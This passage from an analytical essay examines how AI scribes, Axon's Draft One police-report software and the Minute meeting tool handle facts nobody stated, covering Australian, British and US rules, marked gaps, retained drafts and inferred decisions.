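The TGA's rule is clear for much of the metformin consultation, in which nobody names a diagnosis. Recording "Continue metformin, same dose" is administrative because the doctor said it. A scribe designed to add "type 2 diabetes" or the matching code performs a device function. This is true even if it marks the diagnosis as inferred, because it is still suggesting one, though the mark might help the supplier qualify for the exemption. The doctor asked only for "a blood test", so a scribe that fills in HbA1c is probably suggesting an investigation.

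Pointing out a gap is safer than filling it. The TGA treats checks for empty fields and missing data as administrative, so the AI can write "diagnosis not stated" or ask what condition the metformin is for. Asking "Does she have type 2 diabetes?" is riskier, because the question suggests a diagnosis.

"Feet examined, no concerns" is harder to classify. Nobody said it, so it is new clinical content under the general rule. But the TGA's list of device functions covers diagnoses, treatments, investigations and conclusions, and "feet examined" is none of these. "No concerns" might count as a clinical conclusion. So a regulator could treat an unspoken diagnosis as a device function, but it is unclear whether an invented examination is one, even though the examination may be harder to disprove later than the diagnosis.

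The rule is also unclear about relevance. Suppose the clinic links the scribe to the woman's record, which lists twelve conditions, including type 2 diabetes. The scribe could print all twelve and remain an administrative tool, but this would clutter the note. If it picks out diabetes because she takes metformin, it has determined what is relevant, which the discharge letter example rules out. Yet under the function table, a product that selects information is a device only if it selects it to generate diagnostic or treatment suggestions. A scribe that leaves out the other eleven conditions and suggests nothing fits neither column of the table.

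It also matters whether the supplier meant the scribe to infer anything. A product designed only to summarise may still write "type 2 diabetes" by mistake. In *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) says that unintended outputs don't in themselves give a product a new purpose, though it expects manufacturers to make the product behave consistently with its stated purpose. The TGA's guidance has no equivalent sentence. Bateson told the conference that a scribe which starts to record a diagnosis nobody mentioned "starts to be a medical device", but she didn't say whether one accidental diagnosis would be enough.

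If only deliberate inference counted, a company that built a careful system for inferring diagnoses would face device regulation, while a company whose summariser invented them by accident might not. The TGA can reduce this risk by examining the drafts a product writes as well as its marketing material, since the TGA's test includes functionality.

### From the 2025 finding to compliance action

The TGA raised the problem publicly in July 2025 in *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence*. Developers said their products only summarised clinical notes, but users reported that scribes "frequently propose diagnosis or treatment options", which went beyond the products' stated purpose, according to the passage quoted in The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny*. The TGA concluded that suppliers might be breaking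 the law by selling these products.

The finding came from a broad consultation on medical software. *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP), reports that the consultation involved more than 600 stakeholders and received 53 formal responses. "Frequently" is therefore based on what users told the regulator, not on a count of drafts.

The TGA then spent about a year reviewing scribes and talking to suppliers. It looked at public information and materials from developers, according to Medical Forum's *Is there a need for regulation of AI scribes*. In July 2026, Williams, Teague and colleagues reported in *Healthcare software* that medical software was one of the TGA's 12 enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027.

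In August 2026, Tracey Duffy, head of the TGA's product quality division, told a Sydney conference that the review had "moved into compliance action", which would apply to companies whose scribes operated as medical devices without approval. According to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026), she said the review had found scope creep, AI that influenced clinicians' decisions, and poor monitoring of products already in use. She expected some action within 12 months and planned no new legislation, because the TGA considered the existing law flexible enough.

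The TGA has since published the outcome, which Information Age reported in late October in *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026). The regulator identified around 100 suppliers, received 40 replies to a voluntary survey and focused on the 12 most widely used products. Eight of the 12 had functions likely to make them medical devices, two needed more information, and two were unlikely to be devices. The TGA acknowledged that some suppliers might not have considered the requirements before.

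These results are stronger evidence than the 2025 user reports because the regulator assessed particular products. But "likely" is not a final decision, and the 12 products may not be typical of the rest. The count is also based on the products' functions, so a scribe with an "insights" button could be one of the eight even if its ordinary notes contain no unstated diagnoses.

Suppliers now have a reason to describe their products in the regulator's terms. MacAndrew (2026) reports in *Canberra health service pilots Australian built AI scribe* that Canberra's public health service has chosen MedTalk AI, which drafts notes, referral letters and care plans. The article adds that the product doesn't diagnose, triage or recommend treatment. But a drafted care plan could recommend treatment if any item in it didn't come from the clinician, and a general description of the product can't show whether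 every item did.

### Every summary selects something

Bateson suggested at the conference that a good test of what counts as a device is whether it replaces a clinical function. A questioner then argued that scribes also decide what is important enough to write down, "and that is replacing a clinical function". Britain's Royal College of Physicians made the same objection to the MHRA's guidance. It calls scribes "inference machines" because they interpret and prioritise information, and argues that a summary which informs a diagnosis or treatment is decision support "in all but name".

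The objection is right about how summaries work. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, one scribe left out diagnoses that clinicians had stated in 22 consultations, and a rule about new content can't prevent that kind of error. The TGA tells administrative scribes to summarise a patient's record without assessing clinical significance, but choosing what to keep from a long record seems to require some view of what matters.

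An earlier version of the TGA's rule was closer to the critics' position. As quoted in GovTech Review's *TGA focusing on the therapeutic use of AI in health care*, it exempted only scribes that worked "without performing analysis or interpretation". Read literally, that would have denied the exemption to almost every product that writes a summary. The newer wording is easier to enforce because an inspector can check whether a diagnosis in the draft also appears in the transcript, while no similar check can show whether a summary contains interpretation.

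Regulating every summariser as a device would at least make suppliers responsible for monitoring omissions. But suppliers would have less reason to keep their scribes from adding diagnoses, since scribes that didn't add them would be regulated as devices too. The RCP doesn't want scribes to be that limited anyway. Its digital health lead, Anne Kinderlerer, hopes they will help clinicians order the right tests, and the college wants regulation that covers such uses.

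Software companies mostly responded to the 2025 report by asking for clarity. The Medical Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review* describes them as largely welcoming the review, provided it didn't stifle innovation. An industry representative quoted in Rheumatology Republic's article of the same title said the big risk was "fear, doubt and uncertainty" about regulation. Lyrebird Health, one of the companies in the review, now accepts in *TGA Regulation and AI Scribes* that a product can combine device and administrative functions and that a disclaimer can't override what the product does. But Information Age reports that makers still classify their scribes as administrative tools.

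### England's similar line

In October 2025, suppliers that wanted to join England's national registry of scribes had to hold Class I device status, the lowest class, according to NHS's *Latest news*. The MHRA's guidance of 29 July 2026 removed the basis for that requirement. It allows administrative scribes to transcribe, summarise, draft letters and suggest codes. Several of its examples match the TGA's almost word for word, including the ban on deducing codes from implicit information. A month later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 scribes were in use and none was regulated as a medical device.

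The British example of a discharge letter doesn't include the requirement that the product not determine what is relevant in the patient's record. A scribe that picked diabetes from the woman's twelve conditions would therefore be easier to classify as administrative in England than in Australia.

NHS England leaves device status to the MHRA, but under its current guidance, suppliers should describe the safeguards that stop users from instructing a scribe to suggest diagnoses or identify missing parts of a consultation, especially if the scribe isn't a registered device. A scribe can fill a gap in the note by asking a doctor what she found when she looked at a patient's feet. If it told her that she should have checked the feet at a diabetes review, it would be assessing her care and might need to be registered as a device.

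NHS England also warns that a scribe could mistake a patient's hypothetical statement for a confirmed diagnosis. The transcript would include the name of the diagnosis, so a check for unstated diagnoses could miss the error. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, asks hospital boards to make sure that staff know the output may be inaccurate and that someone is accountable for decisions based on it. The RCP objects that leaving scribes outside device regulation puts more of the responsibility for errors on clinicians and hospitals.

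### What American medical coders must ask

American medical coders have long worked under a similar rule. They read signed records and assign the codes that insurers use to decide payment, so they regularly see evidence of a condition that no doctor has named. Under the US government's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting*, a diagnosis code depends on the provider's statement that the patient has the condition. A coder can't assign a diagnosis based on an abnormal laboratory result alone. If the doctor has ordered further tests or prescribed treatment for the abnormality, the coder may ask the doctor whether to add a diagnosis.

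The guidelines do allow some inferences. If a record doesn't specify the type of diabetes, the coder uses type 2 by default. If a patient has both diabetes and neuropathy, the coder may generally assume they are connected unless the record indicates otherwise. Neither assumption lets a coder infer diabetes from metformin. Both are published in advance and apply to every patient, so anyone reading the code can look them up. A reader can't look up an AI scribe's guess, which depends on the model and the conversation.

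Hedges also affect coding. When a doctor in outpatient care calls a diagnosis "probable" or "suspected", coders code the symptoms or whatever else is certain instead of the diagnosis. If a scribe drops the doctor's "likely" and the doctor misses the change, the coder will record a suspected disease as established.

When the record is incomplete, coders and documentation specialists send the doctor a written question called a query. *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2022), from two American professional associations for health records and clinical documentation, AHIMA and ACDIS, explains how to avoid leading the doctor towards an answer. A query should present the relevant evidence from the record and not mention the effect on payment. It may offer several diagnoses if the evidence supports them, along with options such as "other" and "unable to determine". A yes-or-no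 question isn't acceptable for a diagnosis that nobody has documented yet. For the woman on metformin, a query could read:

> The patient takes metformin and reports her morning blood sugars. Please document the condition being treated: type 2 diabetes; raised blood sugar below the diabetic range; another condition (please specify); unable to determine.

The doctor can answer this query quickly, and the alternatives make her less likely to agree to a diagnosis just because it is the only one on the screen. But the query lists diagnoses nobody stated, so an Australian scribe that generated it might count as a device for suggesting them. The open question "What condition does she take metformin for?" avoids the problem under both sets of rules, though the doctor has to type a little more.

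The coder's rule protects the record only if the doctor made the diagnosis in the signed note. If a scribe writes "type 2 diabetes" and a hurried doctor signs the draft, the coder has a provider's statement and no reason to send a query.

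## Axon's Draft One and marked gaps in police reports

Axon, the American company behind the Taser, also makes Draft One, which drafts police reports from body-camera audio. Police in Frederick, Colorado, were among the first to use it, in May 2024. Draft One marks gaps in the draft with bracketed requests for information, which the officer must fill in or delete before submitting the report. American medical coders can make similar requests to a doctor when they see evidence of a condition but no diagnosis.

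A wrong inference in a police report can count against the person it describes, who has no say in the wording. In a California Senate press release, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association said police narratives too often "become the default truth".

### From body-camera audio to a first-person report

According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), as soon as an officer stops recording, the audio uploads and software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can request a draft. The officer selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length from about 200 to 800 words. The software then suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can type or dictate them before a language model writes the draft. By default, Axon blocks Draft One for felonies and arrests,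 but departments can lift the block.

The model works only from words, not the video. It writes in the first person unless the department chooses otherwise, so a guess about what happened can become a claim about what the officer did or saw.

According to Axon's product leaflet *Draft One*, "creativity is turned off to prevent speculation or embellishment". The leaflet doesn't explain how. Developers can reduce the randomness in a language model's output. If that is what Axon means, the drafts will be more predictable but can still contain inferences, because the most probable wording may include an assumption, such as that a couple who argue about picking up a child are the child's parents.

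Axon's *Study Overview* opens with a sample draft about an officer stopping a driver for speeding in a school zone. The draft has seven bracketed gaps, including "[INSERT method of speed determination]". That gap is useful because the case against the driver depends on how the officer measured the speed, and officers rarely say this aloud at the roadside.

Other parts of the sample show how inferences can appear outside the brackets. The officer addresses the driver "by the name on the license, Mike", although software that has only the audio can't read a licence. Axon doesn't print the transcript, so the officer may have read the name aloud, but the driver may also have introduced himself. The officer returns the licence "after a brief check", and the next bracket is for any checks performed on it. An officer who handed the licence straight back would have to delete the bracket and notice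 that the sentence before it is wrong.

### The demonstration in Arvada

*AI Witness* (Kelley, 2025) describes a demonstration by police in Arvada, Colorado. An intern pretended to report a stolen car, and Officer Craig Smith talked to her for seven and a half minutes with his camera on. About five minutes after he switched it off, he had a draft. Every paragraph ended with a bracketed instruction, such as "[INSERT observations of the parking lot and surrounding area]", and Smith said he couldn't copy the text until he had removed them all. He finished editing within ten minutes.

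The draft had two small errors. The intern had spelled out her invented surname as Martines, but the draft had "Martinez". It also had "bank pen" for the vape pen she said she had left in the car. Smith caught both errors, but he was demonstrating the software to a reporter and so had a strong reason to read closely.

The block forces the officer to do something about each gap, but deleting the bracket is enough. Departments can also require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words in a draft. Replacing a bracket with text counts towards this total and deleting one doesn't, so officers have some reason to fill in the missing information. But moving words around also counts, so an officer can reach the target without checking any facts.

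Another optional setting plants absurd sentences in the draft, such as one saying that a spy network turned out to be highly trained squirrels. The officer can't submit or copy the draft without deleting them. Kelley reports that Frederick and Wheat Ridge use this setting, while Arvada and Westminster have turned it off. The setting can catch an officer who doesn't read the draft at all, but one who skims it will notice squirrels and may still miss "Martinez".

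Real errors are occasionally just as absurd. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) reports that AI software in Heber City, Utah, wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. If the film had been a crime drama, the error could have been much harder to spot, even with the transcript.

### "Yeah" and the threatening gesture

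The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, asked in 2025 what the software does when a suspect says "yeah" only to show that they are listening. The group did not document a case, but such answers can be hard to interpret. If an officer says, "So you came round because you were angry with him," and a man answers, "Yeah, I just wanted my stuff back," one draft could report that he confirmed he was angry, and another that he came to collect his belongings.

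Strict fidelity allows either, because "yeah" can't be reworded without deciding what it meant. The model is also unlikely to add a bracket, since nothing appears to be missing. A stricter rule could require the draft to quote both the question and the answer whenever the answer might count as an admission. The report would be longer, but a prosecutor or defence lawyer could judge the exchange for themselves.

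A quotation can mislead because it leaves out tone of voice. Kelley gives the example of a suspect who sarcastically says "Yeah right, I killed him?" On paper it looks worse than it sounded, so the officer would have to describe the tone.

Condensing can also remove important details. An Arvada police spokesman told Kelley that if a suspect under arrest swore at the officer and threatened to kill his whole family, Draft One would write that the suspect "was upset". The spokesman offered this as a sign that the software errs in favour of suspects. But a death threat may be a crime, and a reader who sees only "upset" won't know to look for it in the recording.

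EFF's other example is the sentence "the subject made a threatening gesture". Draft One can't see gestures, so the phrase must have come from somewhere else:

- The officer described the gesture aloud at the scene.
- The officer supplied it while preparing the draft.
- The model inferred it from something like "Get back! Put your hands down!"
- The officer typed it in while editing.

The finished report reads the same in all four cases. The video may show whether the man raised his hand, but "threatening" is an interpretation. A court would want to know whether it came from the officer who was there or from software that inferred it from shouting. The officer could avoid part of the problem by writing "he raised his right fist", which others can compare with the video.

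### Narrating for the camera

Axon's guide advises officers to "narrate out loud" their observations and decisions on the way to a call, at the scene and afterwards. It also suggests repeating what people say, because the camera picks up the officer's voice best, and translating other languages aloud. Doctors who describe an examination for an AI scribe do much the same, but a police recording is itself evidence.

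Narration at the scene is useful because it commits the officer to an account before anyone knows how the case will turn out, and because the video often shows what the officer was describing. If an officer says "his speech is slurred", a lawyer can listen to the driver in the video and disagree.

But an officer who says "he's reaching for something" has put an interpretation into the transcript, and the draft may report it as an event. A reader who followed a link to the source would find the officer's own words, which appear to confirm the report. The advice to repeat what people say can have a similar effect. If a driver says "I had a beer with dinner" and the officer repeats it as "So you've been drinking", the officer's words are the clearest on the recording, and the driver's "yeah" may seem to confirm them.

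Officers can also narrate later, while preparing the draft. Axon (2025) suggests they narrate things they saw, information they received afterwards and their "rationale for decisions". Axon tells officers to think of the narration as an informal memo "for your eyes only". Draft One then polishes it and works it into the text. Axon doesn't store the narration, only a log entry showing that the officer provided some.

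Later narration can supply facts that no microphone could capture, and officers who write reports by hand also rely on memory. But Draft One merges the officer's recollection and the transcript into a single fluent account. If "I smelled cannabis" appears in the report as the reason for a search, the reader can't tell whether the officer mentioned it at the time or only remembered it at her desk. The software could keep the narration and start the sentence with "In my later narration", or put such statements in a separate paragraph.

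The suggestions that appear before drafting prompt the officer to supply missing facts. This can save editing, but her answers go straight into the draft and Axon doesn't keep them separately. If she fills in a bracket instead, comparing the original draft with the finished report shows exactly which words she added.

### Axon's study of finished reports

Axon compared reports that officers wrote alone with reports that they drafted with Draft One and then edited. It took both from departments in its voluntary data-sharing programme and matched them loosely by length and type of incident, which left 59 in each group. Twenty-four outside experts in law enforcement, criminal law, and equity and inclusion rated ten narratives each, with two raters per report. They didn't know which reports involved AI. They scored five qualities from 1 to 5, and the averages were as follows.

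| Quality | Officer alone | Draft One, edited by officer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |

Axon considers the last two differences statistically significant, with p-values of 0.033 and 0.019. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. Axon also counted strong verbs and descriptions applied to suspects, such as "run" instead of "walk", and found fewer in the Draft One reports (p = 0.007). Making six comparisons raises the probability that at least one will produce a low p-value by chance. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, which gives about 0.008, and only the result for strong words falls below that.

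The experts rated the text of the reports on five qualities that did not include accuracy, so a report with an invented detail could score well for completeness. Axon attributes part of the result to its "careful calibration" against speculation, but the study did not test an uncalibrated version. The results also don't show how much of the quality came from the software and how much from the officers' editing.

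Axon suggests that the milder wording may better protect a suspect's right to be presumed innocent. That is plausible if officers tend to exaggerate. But if the suspect did run, "walked" is an error, and reporting a death threat as "upset", as in the Arvada example, would improve the score. Ian Farrell, a law professor quoted by Kelley, worries instead that a model trained on police reports may lean towards incriminating details. Only a comparison with the recordings could show whether the drafts lean, and in which direction.

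### The drafts Axon chose not to keep

When EFF published its investigation in July 2025, Draft One didn't save the original draft. Departments that used another company's records system copied the text into that system, and the draft disappeared when the officer closed the browser tab. An Axon product manager said at a round table that this was by design, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and prosecutors. Prosecutors generally have to give the defence certain kinds of evidence, which might include a draft that contradicts the signed report.

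Another Axon employee compared discarding drafts to using a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF replied that a word-processed report has one author, while Draft One's text comes from two parties. EFF's argument is stronger because an officer who deletes the software's sentence, rather than her own, may be correcting a software mistake, and nobody can count such mistakes once the drafts are gone.

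In June 2025, Axon told departments in its data-sharing programme that it compared generated drafts with the final reports and stored the results (Axon, 2025). Those comparisons could show how often officers change a draft, but not how many errors they miss.

EFF also wrote that departments appeared unable to export a list of officers who had used Draft One. That seems to have been wrong, or at least already out of date, because Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2025), from two months earlier, explains how to export a log for all users and filter it for Draft One. Finding the reports themselves was harder. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they couldn't produce a list of them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 by searching for the disclosure it requires in each one.

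The Prosecuting Attorney's Office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept narratives written with AI. Its reasons, as Kelley quotes them, include that drafts aren't saved, that errors aren't counted, and that the software alone determines which audio is unintelligible. It also warned that some errors are "so small that they will be missed in review". The office left open accepting such reports once it can rely on them. Saved drafts would address the first objection and let people count corrected errors, but they wouldn't help an officer notice "Martinez".

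### What California and Utah now require

California's SB 524, now section 13663 of the state's Penal Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. A report written with AI must name the program and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign the report to verify that its facts are true and correct. The police agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a log of who used the software and which footage it drew on. No draft before the final report counts as the officer's statement, which should make it harder to present the software's mistake as the officer's earlier account.

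Utah requires less. Under the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since May 2025, a report drafted with AI needs a disclaimer and the author's certification that they have read and reviewed it for accuracy. Agencies don't have to keep the draft. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have made agencies publish which safeguards they use, including planted errors and minimum editing. The Senate passed the bill 28 to 0, but the House killed it in March 2026 by striking its enacting clause, according to FastDemocracy's bill record, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

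When California's governor signed SB 524, EFF pointed out that Axon would have to change its product or the police would have to save the drafts themselves. Axon changed the product, and the 2026 guide describes a feature, planned for December 2025, that keeps the draft as it was before the officer inserted it into the report. Axon doesn't save the edited versions, but anyone with the original draft and the signed report can compare them.

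The feature is off by default, so a Californian department that relies on it must turn it on. Another setting deletes each draft along with the footage it came from, and the guide warns departments not to use it if they keep reports longer than footage. Officers can also delete the automatic disclosure from the draft, even though California requires one. According to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*, police in Fresno had few changes to make because their system already produced disclosures and audit trails.

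Retained drafts make it easier to trace the threatening gesture, but not in every case.

| Where the phrase came from | In the transcript | In the first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Officer said it at the scene | Yes | Yes |
| Officer supplied it while preparing the draft | No | Yes |
| Model inferred it | No | Yes |
| Officer typed it in while editing | No | No |

The second and third rows are identical. If the log shows that the officer added no details before drafting, the model probably inferred the gesture. If she added some, a reader can't tell from the draft whether the gesture was among them. California's law covers software that works from an officer's dictation, but it doesn't expressly require the agency to keep the dictation. Axon could fix this by saving the narration and typed answers with the draft.

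### Five ways to mark what nobody said

Suppose an officer stops a car and asks, "Do you know how fast you were going?" The driver answers, "Sorry, I didn't see the sign." Nobody mentions radar. Software drafting the report could handle the missing speed measurement and the possible admission in several ways.

| Method | Example | What the officer must do | What a later reader can see |
|---|---|---|---|
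| Placeholder | "[INSERT how you measured the speed]" | Fill it in or delete it | Nothing, unless someone kept the draft |
| Inline label | "The driver admitted speeding (inferred from his apology)." | Confirm, correct or remove it | The inference and its basis, if the label stays |
| Hedge | "The driver appeared to admit speeding." | Nothing | Doubt, but not whose |
| Separate list | "Inferred: admission of speeding, from 'Sorry, I didn't see the sign.'" | Compare it with the report | The inference and its basis, if the list stays |
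| Retained draft | The original text in another file | Nothing | What the officer changed |

A placeholder is best when the officer knows a fact that the recording lacks, such as whether she used radar, because it gives her no guess to accept in haste. But its wording can still lead her. Axon's sample has a bracket for the "justification" for a warning, which implies that the officer had one, and she may make one up to fill it. Placeholders should leave room for another answer, as the coders' queries to doctors do: "[INSERT how you measured the speed, or state that you did not measure it]".

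Too many placeholders defeat their purpose. Axon's sample report for a verbal warning has seven, including one for the condition of the driver's licence, and an officer who deletes five pointless ones may delete the sixth without reading it. Departments often buy Draft One to save time, which adds to the temptation to skip placeholders. Arvada's spokesman told Kelley that Draft One made report writing 50% to 60% more efficient, though police in Anchorage dropped it after a trial because they found it didn't save significant time.

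Placeholders also mark only the gaps that the model left open. Suppose the recording leaves ten points unresolved, and the software inserts placeholders for eight and guesses the other two. An officer who fills in the eight carefully may trust the rest of the text and sign a report that contains both guesses. Inline labels are meant to mark such guesses, but Axon's guide doesn't describe any, and a model can label a guess only if it detects that it has made one.

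A hedge is the weakest way to mark a gap because, as in clinical notes, readers can't tell whose doubt it expresses. A separate list of gaps keeps the report readable and gives a supervisor something to check, but the officer can ignore it unless the software makes her answer each item.

Links to the source help a reviewer only if the source is right. Draft One shows the transcript and recording beside the draft, while Abridge links clinicians to the evidence for each summary. If the transcription software wrote "bank pen" by mistake, the transcript and the draft contain the same error, and a reviewer can correct it only by checking the audio. Under Axon's default settings for a new user role, officers can read transcripts and generate drafts but can't play the recording until an administrator allows it. A department that relies on officers' review should change that setting first.

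Axon's study doesn't show whether brackets or the transcript view help officers catch errors, because it had no group without them. A department could test this in training by planting plausible errors in practice drafts, such as a wrong street name or an admission nobody made, labelling the suspect sentences in half of the drafts, and counting how many errors officers leave in each half. The labelled drafts should also contain some unlabelled errors, because officers might catch more of the labelled errors while overlooking the others.

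### Marks after signature

A signed report should not contain an unfilled placeholder, and Draft One blocks any report that still has one. If the officer doesn't know what to fill in, writing "I did not record how I measured the speed" is better than deleting the placeholder, because the court can then see that the information is missing.

An officer can remove the label from an inferred statement if she can confirm it herself. She knows whether she used radar or checked a licence, so once she confirms a statement about that, it is her own testimony. But if a driver said "Sorry, I didn't see the sign", she doesn't know whether he was admitting to speeding or just being polite. Signing the report doesn't make that inference a fact, so the report should keep the label or, better, quote the driver.

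California's disclosure stays in the report after the officer signs it, and it makes AI-drafted reports easy to find. But readers can't use it to identify which sentences to doubt, because it is the same whether the software only corrected the grammar or inferred a confession. The retained draft is more useful for that, especially if it still contains its labels and placeholders. A defence lawyer could then see that the software had left the method of measuring speed blank and that the officer had added "radar" herself.

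## Minutes and decisions that nobody put into words

An officer who signs a police report knows what she did, but minutes describe what a group did, and a group can decide something without anyone saying so. The chair suggests a plan, a few people nod, and the meeting moves on. Software that drafts the minutes then has to work out whether the group made a decision.

British councils have tried Minute, software that turns recordings of meetings into draft minutes. The Incubator for AI (i.AI), a team in the British government, built it.

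### What minutes are for

Under Robert's Rules of Order, the best-known American manual of procedure, minutes record mainly what a meeting did, not what its members said. The Chartered Governance Institute, a professional body for company secretaries in Britain and Ireland, also asks for the main points of discussion and, where appropriate, the reasons for decisions. Under Government of Canada guidance, minutes include the names of the people responsible for each action. A minute-taker therefore looks for decisions and who is responsible for acting on them, but people often leave these unsaid.

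Members normally approve the minutes at a later meeting. In English and Welsh councils, the person chairing that meeting signs them, and under the Local Government Act 1972 a court then accepts them as evidence without further proof.

Hansard, the report of debates in the British Parliament, follows a different rule. Its editors remove repetition and correct obvious mistakes, but keep everything that adds to the meaning of a speech. They don't have to work out what the House of Commons decided, because the Speaker puts each question aloud and announces the result. The Commons also keeps a separate record of its decisions, the Votes and Proceedings. A council working group usually has only one record, and its chair usually moves to the next item without stating what was decided.

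### How Minute writes a draft

Minute transcribes the recording, and a language model then writes the minutes using a template. The README in its public code repository lists templates for cabinet meetings, planning committees, care assessments and general meetings.

*It only takes a minute* (Rumens, 2025) describes the planning template that West Berkshire Council helped to test. The software works out who said what and predicts where each agenda item begins, then drafts the minutes item by item. An officer corrects the draft, by hand or with more AI, before the council publishes it. If the software predicts the start of an item wrongly, it could attach "fine, agreed" to the wrong planning application.

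The government also offers a demonstration copy that runs on Amazon's models. According to NDX:Try's *Minute*, the copy's drafts cite the transcript and have sections for key decisions and for action items with owners. The software separates the speakers, but a person has to type in their names.

These headings could encourage inference, since a model given a section called "key decisions" will probably put something in it. OpenAI's *Speaker aware meeting intelligence*, a guide for developers, recommends that every decision and action cite and quote a real segment of the transcript. But a real quotation, like Abridge's links to evidence, doesn't prove the inference. A model could still cite "So we're all fine with that" as proof that everyone agreed.

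The README mentions rules for grammar, tense and formatting, but none about decisions that nobody stated. Developers can add their own templates, so a council that runs its own copy could write such a rule.

The tense rules of reported speech can change what a record means. Suppose one member says "We would move it in March", thinking aloud about a plan that may never happen, and another says "We will move it in March". In the minutes, both become "they would move it in March", which is grammatically correct, but the reader can no longer tell a possibility from a commitment.

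The published trial results are mostly about time and satisfaction. Minute saved an hour of work on the minutes of a 60-minute meeting in early central government tests, according to *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries*, which describes full quality assurance of that analysis as "forthcoming". *Community led innovation in local government*, a report by the Local Government Association, covers the council pilot. i.AI chose 25 councils from 52 applicants, and 22 took part, with more than 400 users. Some users halved their note-taking time, transcription cost about £0.50 a meeting, and councils rated their willingness to recommend the tool at 8.5 out of 10. None of these figures measures how often a draft contained a decision that nobody took.

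Councils also used the planning template for other long or complex meetings. A planning committee normally votes on each application, so its template can reasonably include an outcome for every item. Many items in a strategy session end without one.

The housing ministry is now developing Minute into a tool for frontline staff. According to MHCLG's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026), automated checks of the summaries will run continuously, and no AI-generated text will reach a case record without an officer's review. How useful the checks are will depend on whether an invented decision counts as an error.

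### "So we're all fine with that"

Suppose a council working group is discussing whether to move its housing advice desk from a rented shop to the library. An officer mentions that the shop's lease ends in March. The chair says, "So we're all fine with that." Nobody answers, and she turns to the next item. Ten minutes later someone asks whether the library has a private room for interviews, and a member, Priya Shah, says, "I'll look into it."

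A system that infers freely might write:

> The group unanimously agreed to move the advice desk to the library by the end of March. Action: Priya Shah to arrange the move.

| In the draft | In the recording | What it commits people to |
|---|---|---|
| A decision to move | The chair's remark | The council gives up the shop |
| Unanimous consent | No audible objection | Every member shares responsibility, even one who was shaking her head |
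| Priya as owner of the move | "I'll look into it", after a question about a room | Priya has to run a project instead of making a phone call |
| A deadline in March | The date when the lease ends | Priya is late if the desk moves in April |

The draft might even name the wrong person. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes how speech recognition can join a short remark to a longer one by somebody else. A remark as short as "I'll look into it" could be attributed to whoever asked about the room.

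Strict fidelity avoids all of this:

> The officer said that the lease on the shop ends in March. The chair said, "So we're all fine with that." Priya Shah said she would look into it.

Nobody could act on these minutes. The officer who has to give notice on the shop can't tell whether to do so, and by next month Priya may not remember what "it" was. A more useful draft would infer less than the first and more than the second:

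> The chair suggested moving the advice desk to the library, and nobody objected aloud. Priya Shah will find out whether the library has a private room. The group set no deadline. Can the group confirm whether it decided to move the desk?

This still assumes that "that" meant the move and "it" meant the room, but the surrounding conversation supports both readings.

### When silence means yes

Silence sometimes counts as consent. Under Robert's Rules, a chair can settle routine business by asking whether anyone objects, pausing, and announcing the result if nobody does. Members know in advance what their silence will mean, and a single objection forces a vote. A remark like "So we're all fine with that" doesn't ask for objections, and an informal group may have no rule about what happens if nobody replies.

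A drafting system therefore needs the group's rules and the length of the silence, as well as the words spoken. A transcript without timings doesn't show whether the chair waited five seconds or not at all.

Silence doesn't show that people approve, even where a rule counts it as consent. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026), a paper on collective decisions, cites research in which silence under consensus rules hid the bargaining power of the largest members and the opposition of ministers who wanted to avoid blame. Minutes of such decisions could accurately have recorded that nobody objected, but not that everyone supported the proposal.

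The Model Business Corporation Act, which many American states follow, generally treats a director who was present when the board acted as having agreed. One exception is when the minutes record her dissent. If a draft leaves out that dissent and nobody notices, she may share responsibility for a decision she opposed.

People can also agree aloud and mean different things. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) includes instructions for a model to look for moments when participants used similar language or moved on without objection, and then write a question that tests what each of them meant. In the working group, the question could be when the desk in the shop would close. If one member answers "March" and another says "only once we've seen the library", they never agreed on when to close it.

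Some evidence suggests that language models can recognise agreement when people express it. In *Finding Common Ground* (2025), a model acting as judge detected agreement well in simulated decision conferences, and models outperformed some specialised systems on standard datasets. But the simulated participants were also language models, which state their positions in text, whereas a silent member of a working group gives the judge no text to assess.

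### Invented decisions and wrongly assigned actions

In *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues at Microsoft looked for errors in how AI assistants answer questions about meetings. They used 20 transcripts of product design meetings, research meetings and parliamentary sessions. GPT-5.2 wrote up to 200 questions per transcript that a participant might naturally ask, concentrating on the kinds that had already exposed errors. Three assistants answered the questions. GPT-5.2 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and for completeness, using only the transcript, question and answer. A score of 3 or lower on either counted as a failure.

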